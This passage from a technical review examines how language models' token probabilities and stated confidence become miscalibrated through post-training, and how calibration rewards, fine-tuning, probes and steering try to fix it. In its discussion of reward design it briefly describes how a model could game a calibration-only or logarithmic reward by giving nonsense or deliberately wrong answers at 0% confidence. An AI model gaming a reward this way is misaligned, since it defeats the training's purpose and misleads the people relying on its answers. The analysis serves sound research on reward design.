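For questions without answer options, the researchers had the model write an answer and then asked it whether that answer was true or false. They used the probability of "true" as the model's confidence. Without examples in the prompt, this confidence was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, it was reasonably calibrated. On short-answer questions, it became more informative when the prompt also included several other answers the model had written.

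They also trained models to predict, before writing any answer, whether they would get a question right. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used whether each was right as a training label, so a question with 20 right and 10 wrong answers trained the model to predict a probability of two thirds. On new trivia questions, the predictions were very well calibrated. On arithmetic and programming, the predictions were still somewhat informative but often poorly calibrated, and the models were mostly underconfident.

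Pretraining favours calibration because it uses a proper scoring rule. A model's loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, so it does best by giving the true probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* derives a simple version of this for whole texts. Let $A$ be the set of texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability, $\hat{P}(A)$ the total probability the model gives them, and $P(A)$ their share of real text. Now multiply the model's probabilities in $A$ by a factor $s$ and rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. The loss becomes

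$$L(s) = L(1) - P(A)\ln s + \ln\big(1 + (s-1)\hat{P}(A)\big)$$

and its slope at $s = 1$ is $\hat{P}(A) - P(A)$. If the model gives these texts 90% of its probability but they make up only 80% of real text, the slope is 0.1, and a slightly smaller $s$ lowers the loss. Training should therefore shrink the difference towards zero. The argument concerns the probabilities of texts and a single threshold, so it makes good calibration on exams plausible but does not guarantee it.

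According to the same paper, even a text predictor that is well calibrated at this stage has to get some facts wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, it can be expected to make up at least about 20% of the birthdays it gives.

### What post-training does to token probabilities

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots GPT-4's calibration on the same part of the MMLU exam before and after post-training. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 to 0.074, which the report describes as a significant loss of calibration.

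Both figures look small partly because the plots count all four options of each question, not just the chosen one. If a model gives its chosen option $g$ too much probability on average, it gives the other three $g$ too little in total, so the average error per option is about $2g/4 = g/2$. An ECE of 0.074 would then mean that GPT-4 was overconfident in its chosen answers by about 15 percentage points.

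Open-weight models behave similarly. *DiCal* (2026) found Llama 3.1 8B well calibrated on MMLU before post-training and clearly overconfident in several post-trained versions. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, left Mistral 7B fairly well calibrated. Adding direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, made calibration much worse.

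The difference makes sense because supervised fine-tuning still uses the logarithmic loss, while reinforcement learning and DPO have other objectives. Suppose option A has a 60% chance of being right and option B 40%. Under the logarithmic loss, the best probabilities are 60% and 40%. If the model instead receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and chooses A with probability $x$, its expected reward is

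$$0.6x + 0.4(1-x) = 0.4 + 0.2x$$

which is highest at $x = 1$. The model learns to choose A every time, and its token probability becomes 100% for an answer that is right 60% of the time.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, reached the same conclusion for DPO and for two common reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. They restored the calibration of token probabilities by adding another round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning.

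A much simpler repair can also work. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested models trained with human feedback, which at first seemed badly calibrated. They then flattened the probabilities with a temperature $T$:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

One temperature, $T$ = 2.5, largely fixed calibration on three different sets of questions, so much of the original information had survived in compressed form. If a model gives one option 97% and three others 1% each, this temperature lowers the 97% to 68% without changing which option comes first. The researchers warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that no temperature can undo. For example, if the model gave one option exactly 100%, that option would stay at 100% at any temperature.

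### Why Tian et al. and Xiong et al. seemed to disagree

If post-training makes a model's token probabilities less well calibrated, its stated confidence might be more reliable. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested this on five post-trained models in *Just Ask for Calibration* and concluded that stated confidence is often better calibrated than token probabilities.

Most of those models did not reveal their token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by drawing ten answers and taking the share of the most common one. The paper's main tables therefore compare stated confidence with sample agreement, not with token probabilities read directly from a model. In a separate test using Llama 2's token probabilities, post-training generally made their calibration worse. The table gives average ECE over three question sets: TriviaQA, SciQ (science questions), and TruthfulQA.

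| Model | Agreement among ten | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.247 | 0.192 | 0.098 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.282 | 0.230 | 0.107 |
| Claude 2 | 0.226 | 0.207 | 0.131 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.274 | 0.218 | 0.135 |
| Claude 1 | 0.241 | 0.251 | 0.199 |

Stated confidence in a single guess had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than agreement in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set, though often by a small margin. Asking for four guesses with a probability for each gave a large improvement.

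These results conflict with Xiong and colleagues' much less than the two papers' conclusions suggest. With one guess, GPT-4's average ECE was 0.192 in Tian and colleagues' study and 0.180 in Xiong and colleagues'. The comparison is approximate because Tian and colleagues describe their ECE as an average "(squared)" error. The conclusions differ because Xiong and colleagues judged stated confidence against perfect calibration and found that it fell short, while Tian and colleagues judged it against another imperfect estimate.

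Measured calibration also depends on the choice of questions. GPT-4's ECE with one guess was 0.024 on TriviaQA, 0.201 on SciQ and 0.350 on TruthfulQA, so a study of trivia alone would have found excellent calibration. TruthfulQA is also poorly suited to estimating confidence from agreement between samples, because misconceptions tend to recur in every sample. Errors tend not to recur this way in the maths problems on which agreement worked best for Xiong and colleagues.

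The papers use similar names for different measures of discrimination. Unlike AUROC, the "AUC" of Tian and colleagues measures how accurate the remaining answers are as one drops the least confident ones, so an accurate model scores well even if its confidence is useless. GPT-4's AUC of 0.937 on TriviaQA therefore does not contradict its AUROC of 0.627 in the other study. By their measure, Tian and colleagues found no consistent advantage for stated confidence, and for Claude 1, agreement was better on all three question sets.

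Yang and colleagues found that wording explains part of the remaining overconfidence. Chain of thought did not help in tests by Tian and colleagues, probably because reasoning adds little to factual recall.

### Reward models that favour high confidence

Stated confidence was still too high in most of these tests, and one proposed cause is training on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to score the preferred answer higher. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to write answers that score highly. If the reward model gives extra points for a confident tone, the assistant will learn to use one.

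Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models for this bias. They took pairs of better and worse answers from an existing test set and added a line stating a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10 out of 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of an answer differed only in stated confidence, the reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether the answer was good or bad.

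To measure how this bias affects the assistant, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with PPO and tested them on six sets of questions. The next table averages the Llama 3 results without chain of thought. The last column adds accuracy and ECE, which again gives a rough estimate of mean confidence.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 51.5% | 0.551 | 0.426 | 94% |
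| PPO | 54.1% | 0.545 | 0.411 | 95% |
| PPO, asking for confidence | 53.8% | 0.506 | 0.459 | 100% |
| PPO, retrained reward model | 54.4% | 0.556 | 0.375 | 92% |
| PPO, adjusted reward | 53.6% | 0.542 | 0.334 | 87% |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but in their figures for Llama 3, expected calibration error (ECE) fell in 9 of 12 comparisons across question sets, with and without chain of thought. Estimated mean confidence rose in all 12, but usually by only about a point, and accuracy rose more.

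The third row provides much better evidence. Here some training prompts asked for a confidence, so the biased reward model scored answers that included one. Estimated confidence rose to almost 100% on every question set, and the AUROC fell to nearly 0.5. Ordinary PPO used no such prompts, which may be why its effect was so small. The bias can clearly produce extreme overconfidence, but how much it adds to overconfidence in commercial models depends on how often their training data contain explicit statements of confidence.

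The last two rows are the paper's remedies. One retrains the reward model to score high confidence above low confidence on good answers, and the reverse on bad ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward. It removes the confidence line, obtains a score $\hat{r}$ for the bare answer, compares it with a running average $\bar{r}$, and takes account of the stated confidence $s$, between 0 and 1:

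$$r = \hat{r} + 2(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

If an answer scores 0.5 above average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.4 to the reward, and stating 20% subtracts 0.3. For an answer 0.5 below average, the signs are reversed.

Both remedies lowered ECE without reducing accuracy, but neither made Llama 3's confidence noticeably better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The adjusted reward is also not a proper scoring rule. Because it is linear in the stated confidence $s$, stating 100% gives the highest expected reward whenever the answer's expected score is above average, however unsure the model is, and stating 0% does so whenever the expected score is below average. The reward also depends on a reward model's score for the answer instead of whether the answer is correct.

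### Grading that gives a guess more credit than "I don't know"

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* blames tests that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. In its opening example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it declines those 40 questions and about 70 if it guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that the main scores of nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.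 The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit.

They propose telling the model in each question to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$, and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. With a chance $p$ of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$, while declining scores zero. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty for an error is 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds.) In the example above, the 40 guesses would now gain 10 points and lose 90, so the guessing model would score −20 and the cautious one 60.

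The arithmetic is sound, but the paper reports no experiment that trains models under both kinds of grading to measure the difference. Zeng and colleagues provide some indirect support. In their comparison, reasoning models trained to solve problems declined far fewer factual questions than the chat model they came from. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense extend the argument to calibration in general. They argue that developers who optimise accuracy and never measure calibration will not notice when training harms it.

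Exam grading better explains why models answer questions they should decline than why they state the confidence levels they do. If a grader looks only at the answer, a model gets the same score whether it states 20% or 99% confidence. Such grading doesn't keep stated confidence accurate, but it doesn't directly reward high confidence either.

### Adding a calibration term to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, make the stated number count. Their model reasons, gives an answer, analyses its uncertainty and ends with a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $y$ = 1 for a right answer and $y$ = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is correctness minus the squared error of the confidence:

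$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

A right answer at full confidence earns 1, and a wrong one at full confidence earns −1. At zero confidence, both earn 0. If the answer has a true chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on $q$, and it disappears when $q = p$, so the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being correct. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which increases with $p$. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct earns 0.36 on average and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, so the model gains nothing by choosing a bad answer it can be certain about.

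If the reward contains only the squared error of the stated confidence, a model could get a perfect score by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. When the stated confidence $q$ equals the true chance $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is $-p(1-p)$, which is −0.24 for an answer with a 60% chance of being correct but 0 for one that is certain to be wrong. Damani and colleagues point out that some earlier training methods had this flaw because they optimised calibration alone.

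Not every proper scoring rule solves the problem when added to correctness. With the logarithmic score, the best expected reward is

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

At $p$ = 0.6 the expected reward is −0.07, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which gets a reward of 0. An honest attempt is better only when its chance of being right is above about 65%. Squared error avoids this problem because its penalty never exceeds 1, the reward for a right answer.

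One side effect is that the incentive to improve is weaker on hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% increases $p^2$ by 0.03, while raising it from 80% to 90% increases $p^2$ by 0.17. Under a plain reward for correctness, both improvements increase the expected reward by 0.1.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model that had only been pretrained, in two experiments. One used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the examples and both from another third, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The other experiment used maths problems. They then tested each trained model on the kind of task it had trained on and on several others, such as trivia, common sense and graduate-level science. Each table cell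 gives accuracy, ECE and AUROC.

| Training | Familiar task | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7%, 0.53, 0.54 | 53.3%, 0.40, 0.54 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0%, 0.37, 0.50 | 53.9%, 0.46, 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, with calibration | 62.1%, 0.03, 0.69 | 56.2%, 0.21, 0.68 |
| None | 56.1%, 0.39, 0.56 | 47.8%, 0.45, 0.53 |
| Maths, correctness only | 72.9%, 0.26, 0.47 | 52.5%, 0.49, 0.52 |
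| Maths, with calibration | 72.7%, 0.10, 0.67 | 50.9%, 0.25, 0.60 |

On familiar tasks, the calibration term cost less than 1 point of accuracy and removed most of the calibration error. Discrimination improved too.

Training for correctness alone lowered ECE on familiar tasks, but only because accuracy rose. In the HotpotQA experiment, accuracy plus ECE rose from about 93% to 100% on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks, so the model ended up stating nearly full confidence every time, although its reward did not depend on the confidence it stated. The paper does not explain this. One possibility is that reinforcement learning makes a model's most common outputs even more common, and the untrained model already stated high confidence most of the time.

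On unfamiliar tasks, training with the calibration term gave roughly half the ECE of training for correctness alone, but the resulting values, 0.21 and 0.25, are still poor. When repeated attempts at a question produced different answers, the model's stated confidences in those answers often added up to more than 100%, which cannot be right if only one answer is correct. On HotpotQA, though, the sums were close to 100%.

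As an alternative, Damani and colleagues trained a separate classifier, a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B, to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. On HotpotQA the classifier came close to the new method, with an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66. On maths it matched the method's ECE and had a better AUROC, 0.78 against 0.67. In both experiments it did worse than the new method on unfamiliar tasks, and it requires running two models.

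The improvement comes mostly from the reward and only partly from the written analysis of uncertainty. In the HotpotQA experiment, asking the correctness-only model for such an analysis lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the calibration-trained model to skip the analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut its replies to less than half their length.

The researchers also trained a version of the model on 500 examples of good analysis written by DeepSeek-R1 before reinforcement learning. After maths training, this version had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on both familiar tasks (0.08) and unfamiliar ones (0.18), but its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks dropped to 43.8%, below that of the untrained model. A user who needs right answers would probably choose the version without this step.

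Later work has extended the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) builds on the method to train models that give a distribution of answers instead of a single one. The main results above come from one model with 7 billion parameters, so they do not establish that a much larger model that has already had extensive post-training would gain as much.

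### Fine-tuning a model to state better numbers

Reinforcement learning is an indirect way to teach a number, because the model has to try out different confidences and learns only from the one it happened to write. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses supervised fine-tuning instead. A model computes a probability $\pi_c$ for every confidence level $c$ it could write next, and the method scores all of these levels at once, with what the paper calls a tokenized Brier score:

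$$\text{loss} = \sum_c \pi_c\,(c-y)^2$$

If the answer has a true chance $p$ of being right, the expected loss is

$$\sum_c \pi_c\,(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

which is lowest when all the probability is on the level closest to $p$. Nobody has to work out the right confidence for each question beforehand, because over many examples the right-or-wrong outcomes are enough. The trained model's improved calibration carried over to other ways of expressing confidence, but whether it extends to complex conversations remains open.

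Another approach computes a confidence target for each question and trains the model to state it. Cacioli (2026) tested this in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* on Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model that stated near-maximal confidence for 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and set the target by how many were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The aim was for the model to state in one reply a confidence level that would otherwise take ten samples to estimate.

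Cacioli had registered the procedure in advance, including a rule to train only on questions where the most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn wrong answers. The experiment failed on 1,000 new questions, where AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The registered plan called for stopping at that point.

The rule caused the failure by removing nearly all the low targets. The model got most questions either right all ten times or wrong all ten times, and the rule dropped the 893 questions with a wrong majority answer. Almost every remaining example taught the model to write a high number, which it already did.

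After seeing the first result, Cacioli decided to repeat the training with all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. Cacioli also trained another copy with the same targets shuffled between questions. Its AUROC was 0.501, so the gain came from the targets, not from practice with the format.

The rescued model used only two confidence levels. It stated 95% for about half the questions and was right on 77.1% of them, and it stated 5% for the rest and was right on 22.3%. Its mean confidence of 50% matches its accuracy almost exactly, but its expected calibration error is about 0.18. A program could correct this by replacing 95% with 77% and 5% with 22%.

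Accuracy again fell by about 7.5 points. The drop was nearly the same with and without the wrong answers in the training data, so those answers probably did not cause it. On MMLU, which the training had not included, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%. The model is unlikely to have gained that much knowledge from 2,000 trivia questions. The trained model wrote its answers in a different, shorter form, which Cacioli lists as one possible explanation.

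The paper also overstates how well ten samples would do. It reports an AUROC of 0.999 for them and calculates that the trained model recovers about 77.5% of that signal. But the 0.999 seems to come from counting correct answers, which requires the answer key. A user without the key can only count how many answers match each other, and those answers may all be wrong.

The positive result comes from one training run of one small model, and Cacioli calls for a replication with the new procedure registered in advance. A larger model might answer more of the questions correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. Its training targets would then include more values between 5% and 95%, which it would need to learn more than two confidence levels.

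## What models represent internally and what they say

An overconfident model may lack information about which of its answers are wrong, or it may have that information but not reflect it in its stated confidence. Results from the small Gemma model that Cacioli fine-tuned suggest the second. Before fine-tuning, the model's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers little better than guessing, but a simple classifier using its internal state at the end of each answer reached an AUROC of 0.805 on the same questions. Several papers from 2026 conclude that overconfidence is mainly a failure of reporting, but whether that is correct depends on what such classifiers detect.

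### Reading activations and changing them

A language model processes text in layers. At each token, every layer passes on a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation in the list $h$ by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

Researchers record the activations for many questions, note whether the model answered each one correctly, and choose the weights $w$ so that the score $s$ predicts the outcome. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations along which the score increases.

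A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may never use it. To test whether a direction affects what the model writes, researchers use activation steering, which adds a multiple of a vector $v$ to the activations while the model is running:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

If stated confidence rises when $\alpha$ is positive and falls when it is negative, the direction influences the output.

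### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Using a prompt that asked only for an answer, they trained a probe to predict how often the model got each question right in 50 attempts. Using another that asked only for the model's confidence that it could answer correctly, they trained a second probe to predict the confidence it would state. Both probes read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

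In the pretrained version of Qwen, the probes explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence on new questions. Miao and Ungar then compared the two directions by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{w_1 \cdot w_2}{\lVert w_1 \rVert \, \lVert w_2 \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. A value of 0.04 corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees, so moving the activations along one direction hardly changes the other probe's score. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has a good estimate of its accuracy but does not use it when it states a confidence.

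A cosine near zero is weak evidence for this because unrelated directions normally have a cosine near zero. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.017 for Qwen's 3,584 dimensions. Perpendicular probes can also give the same scores, for example when two activations always rise and fall together and each probe reads only one of them.

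Miao and Ungar anticipated this objection and repeated the comparison with ten directions for each quantity. The mean angle between the two sets was 76 to 80 degrees, depending on the layer, compared with an average of 79 for random sets. When they removed all ten accuracy directions from the activations, a new confidence probe explained 96% to 99% as much variance as before. When they removed the confidence directions instead, the figure for the accuracy probe was 72% to 96%. The strongest correlation between combinations of the two sets was 0.40. The two sets therefore overlap somewhat, but a large hidden overlap is unlikely in this model.

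Separate directions for accuracy and confidence explain poor discrimination better than they explain inflated confidence. Even complete separation would not explain the inflation. A model that estimated its chance of success perfectly but always stated 20 points more would be overconfident, yet its two directions would be identical because the constant $b$ would absorb the 20 points.

Miao and Ungar also tested a third prompt, which asked for both a confidence and a solution. Here they found the accuracy and confidence directions differently: for each, they subtracted the average activations of low cases from those of high cases. The cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 with the confidence-only prompt and −0.63 with the joint prompt. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving a problem disrupts the confidence estimate. But the joint prompt asks for the confidence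 first, and they read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has started reasoning, so the change in instructions is a more likely cause. The +0.26 also shows that the near-perpendicular result depends partly on how the directions are found.

### Making a model state the probe's estimate

To build a steering vector, Miao and Ungar asked for confidence in each question with 11 different instructions, ranging from extreme caution to no special instruction. For each question, they subtracted the average activations when confidence was below 25% from those when it was above 75%, and then averaged the differences over questions. Difficulty cannot explain this vector, because every comparison is within one question. Steering changed mean stated confidence on MATH, a set of competition problems, as follows:

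| Steering strength $\alpha$ | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23% | 51% | 65% | 89% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 29% | 45% | 71% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 36% | 66% | 84% | 93% |

Vectors from MATH also shifted confidence on three other question sets. The effect was weak in Qwen, whose mean confidence on MMLU moved from 58% to 69% over the same range. Vectors from the pretrained models also shifted confidence in the post-trained versions, so post-training had not removed the direction.

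The full method has two stages. The accuracy probe first estimates the model's chance $\hat{a}_q$ of answering question $q$ correctly, with a correction fitted on separate questions. If $g(\alpha)$ is the mean confidence at steering strength $\alpha$, the method then picks the strength that should produce the estimate:

$$\alpha_q = g^{-1}(\hat{a}_q)$$

With the Llama figures in the table, an estimate of 29% corresponds to a steering strength of −0.5, and an estimate of 71% to +0.5. The model states its confidence 50 times under this steering, and the final figure is the mean of those 50 values.

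On MATH, the method lowered ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. Miao and Ungar describe this as a fourfold to sevenfold improvement, but ECE fell by factors of 4.0, 10.6 and 3.4. They report calibration results only for MATH, although they tested steering on all four question sets.

The final figure is essentially the probe's estimate, which a program could display without steering the model or asking it 50 times. The low ECE confirms that the activations contain useful information and that steering is precise. It does not show that the model could have reported the estimate by itself, which a model trained with a calibration reward has to do. The comparison also favours the new method, because that method learned from graded questions while the unsteered confidence had no correction. A fairer comparison would use the stated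 confidence after Platt scaling, which the paper does not test.

### Which parts of a model raise its confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They tested post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU and two sets of factual questions, PopQA and NQOpen. Each model first answered the question, then gave its confidence as a number from 0 to 99.

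A written number is hard to trace through a network because it jumps from one value to another. Zhao and colleagues instead used logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. Just before the model wrote its confidence, they computed

$$L = \text{mean logit of } \{70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99\} - \text{mean logit of } \{0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30\}$$

using the first token of each number. $L$ is high when the model favours high confidence. When the researchers replaced the model's answer, the change in $L$ had a correlation of 0.82 with the change in stated confidence for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama.

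For each wrong answer, they copied the conversation and replaced the answer with the correct one. They kept the cases where this sharply lowered $L$, meaning the model was more confident in its own error than in the correct answer. They then estimated how much each connection inside the model contributed to the change in $L$ by multiplying the difference in the connection's signal between the two versions by how strongly $L$ responds to that signal.

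Each layer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes the information at each token. In Qwen, nearly all the highest-ranked parts were MLP blocks in layers 24 to 35, and block 30 had the largest effect on the factual questions. In Llama, head 3 in layer 14 mattered most, followed by MLP block 27 and head 18 in layer 13. Most of the top parts were the same across question sets. Removing the 3,000 strongest connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, reduced $L$ by 74% to 79% on PopQA and NQOpen.

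The researchers then changed the top ten parts while the model stated its confidence. They either replaced each part's output with an average from the copies with correct answers or used steering to push it in that direction:

| ECE | Unchanged | Replaced by average | Best steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.295 | 0.111 |
| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.374 | 0.103 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.188 |
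| Llama, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Llama, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.074 |

Lowering stated confidence alone would reduce ECE here, so the Brier score is a better test. For Llama on PopQA, raising the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. The answers were the same, so the stated confidence had become less informative. On MMLU, Qwen was right 62.5% of the time. Stating 62.5% confidence for every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.234, better than its best score with steering, 0.263. Platt scaling had a lower ECE than steering in all four comparisons the paper reports. Zhao and colleagues say that they want to explain overconfidence by editing its cause, and do not claim to beat ordinary corrections.

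Their most informative control used other replacement answers. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen had answered "architect", but the right answer was "politician". Across such questions, $L$ fell by an average of 8.5 when the researchers inserted the right answer, 7.7 when they inserted another plausible wrong one, such as "priest", and 8.7 when they inserted an unrelated phrase of similar length, such as "board game". The parts they found therefore raise confidence in the model's own answer, almost regardless of whether it is true.

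These parts make up only some of the confidence system. Zhao and colleagues had set aside the cases where the right answer raised $L$, and in those cases the same search found a top ten that shared no parts with the first.

### Confidence computed before anyone asks for it

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied when a model computes its confidence. They worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B on trivia, without chain of thought. Their prompt contained the question and the model's answer, then a line break, then the request to state its confidence. A model processes each token using only that token and earlier ones, so its activations at the line break cannot reflect the request.

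Steering at the line break nevertheless changed the confidence the model later stated, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the next token had no effect. At the colon just before the model states its confidence, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. The researchers also copied the line break's activations from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the stated confidence, and those from a high-confidence question raised it, even though the question and answer stayed the same.

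To trace how confidence information reaches the stated figure, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention from the final colon to certain earlier tokens. With a short prompt, blocking the question and answer changed about 10% of the stated figures, no more than a control did. Blocking the line break changed about 21%. They conclude that the model evaluates its answer as it finishes writing it, stores the result at the line break and retrieves it when asked for its confidence.

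The path from the line break to the colon is probably one route among several. Blocking it had no effect with a longer prompt, perhaps because the information also travelled through the tokens in between. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, the signal was also spread over the written reasoning. Copying activations at the line break changed that model's confidence, but erasing them did not.

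The stored signal contains more than token probability. Six measures of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained another 38%. Kumaran and colleagues see this as evidence of a richer evaluation of the answer, but the extra variance may not reflect correctness. The average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.71). Xiong and colleagues found a similarly narrow advantage for token probability in 2023.

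In a follow-up, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that stated confidence omits some of what a model represents internally. They showed Gemma its own answers and asked whether each was correct. Among the wrong answers, a probe at the line break predicted with an AUROC of 0.958 which ones Gemma would reject, compared with 0.715 for the best combination of stated confidence and other measures from the model's output. But Gemma accepted 68% of its wrong answers, so even if it had reported its verdicts faithfully, it would have endorsed most of its errors.

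### Self-knowledge or difficulty?

A probe trained on right and wrong answers can succeed by detecting which questions are hard. Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe could be doing this, because it reads the activations before the model has produced an answer. Their comparisons within a single question rule out difficulty as an explanation only for the confidence vector.

Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, compared such probes with an outside classifier given only a numerical summary of the question's text. On trivia questions, the outside classifier predicted errors better than the probe for five of six models. For the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, the probe did better, with an AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.759 for the outside classifier and 0.580 for stated confidence.

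Another test is to predict one model's errors from a different model's activations. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Masked by Consensus* with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On the full question sets, another model's activations usually worked about as well as the model's own. The researchers suspected this was because two models were both right or both wrong on about 75% to 80% of the questions. On questions that only one of the two got right, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for maths. So these models' activations seem to contain a little information about their own factual accuracy that other models' activations lack. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found no such advantage when Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B learned to predict their own and each other's results on MMLU. The predictor's strength mattered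 more than whether it had produced the answers itself.

Comparing a right and a wrong attempt at the same question holds difficulty fixed. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe did better than chance on 73 such pairs, with an AUROC of 0.740. But a simple classifier using only the words in the same 48 tokens as the probe identified the right attempt in 75% of the pairs, so the signal was already visible in the text.

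Probes may also detect what a model believes about its answer. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four models judge their own answers to maths and film questions, then compared wrong answers that a model accepted with right answers that it rejected. A direction that represents correctness should give the rejected right answers higher scores. Lu found directions using only correctness labels from one subject and tested them on the other. In all eight tests, the accepted wrong answers scored higher. This suggests that what carries over between subjects is mostly the model's own opinion, which gives no warning when the model believes its wrong answer. Lu deliberately selected cases where belief and truth conflict, so the result does not show how common they are.

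Information about difficulty is still useful for calibration, whether or not it counts as self-knowledge. If a model's activations distinguish easy questions from hard ones but it states 95% confidence for both, its stated confidence omits that information. The probe results support this modest version of the reporting explanation, but they don't establish that the model could easily use the information. Kumaran and colleagues could read correctness from the activations even at tokens where steering had no effect on stated confidence.

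### New tasks and larger models

Probes usually transfer between similar tasks but often fail on different ones. Probes that Cencerrado and colleagues trained on trivia reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.88 on questions about which country a city is in, but only 0.50 to 0.60 on the school maths problems in GSM8K. Directions learned from different narrow question sets were mostly perpendicular, which suggests that some of them detected features of the question set. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) also found reasonable transfer within a subject and inconsistent transfer between subjects.

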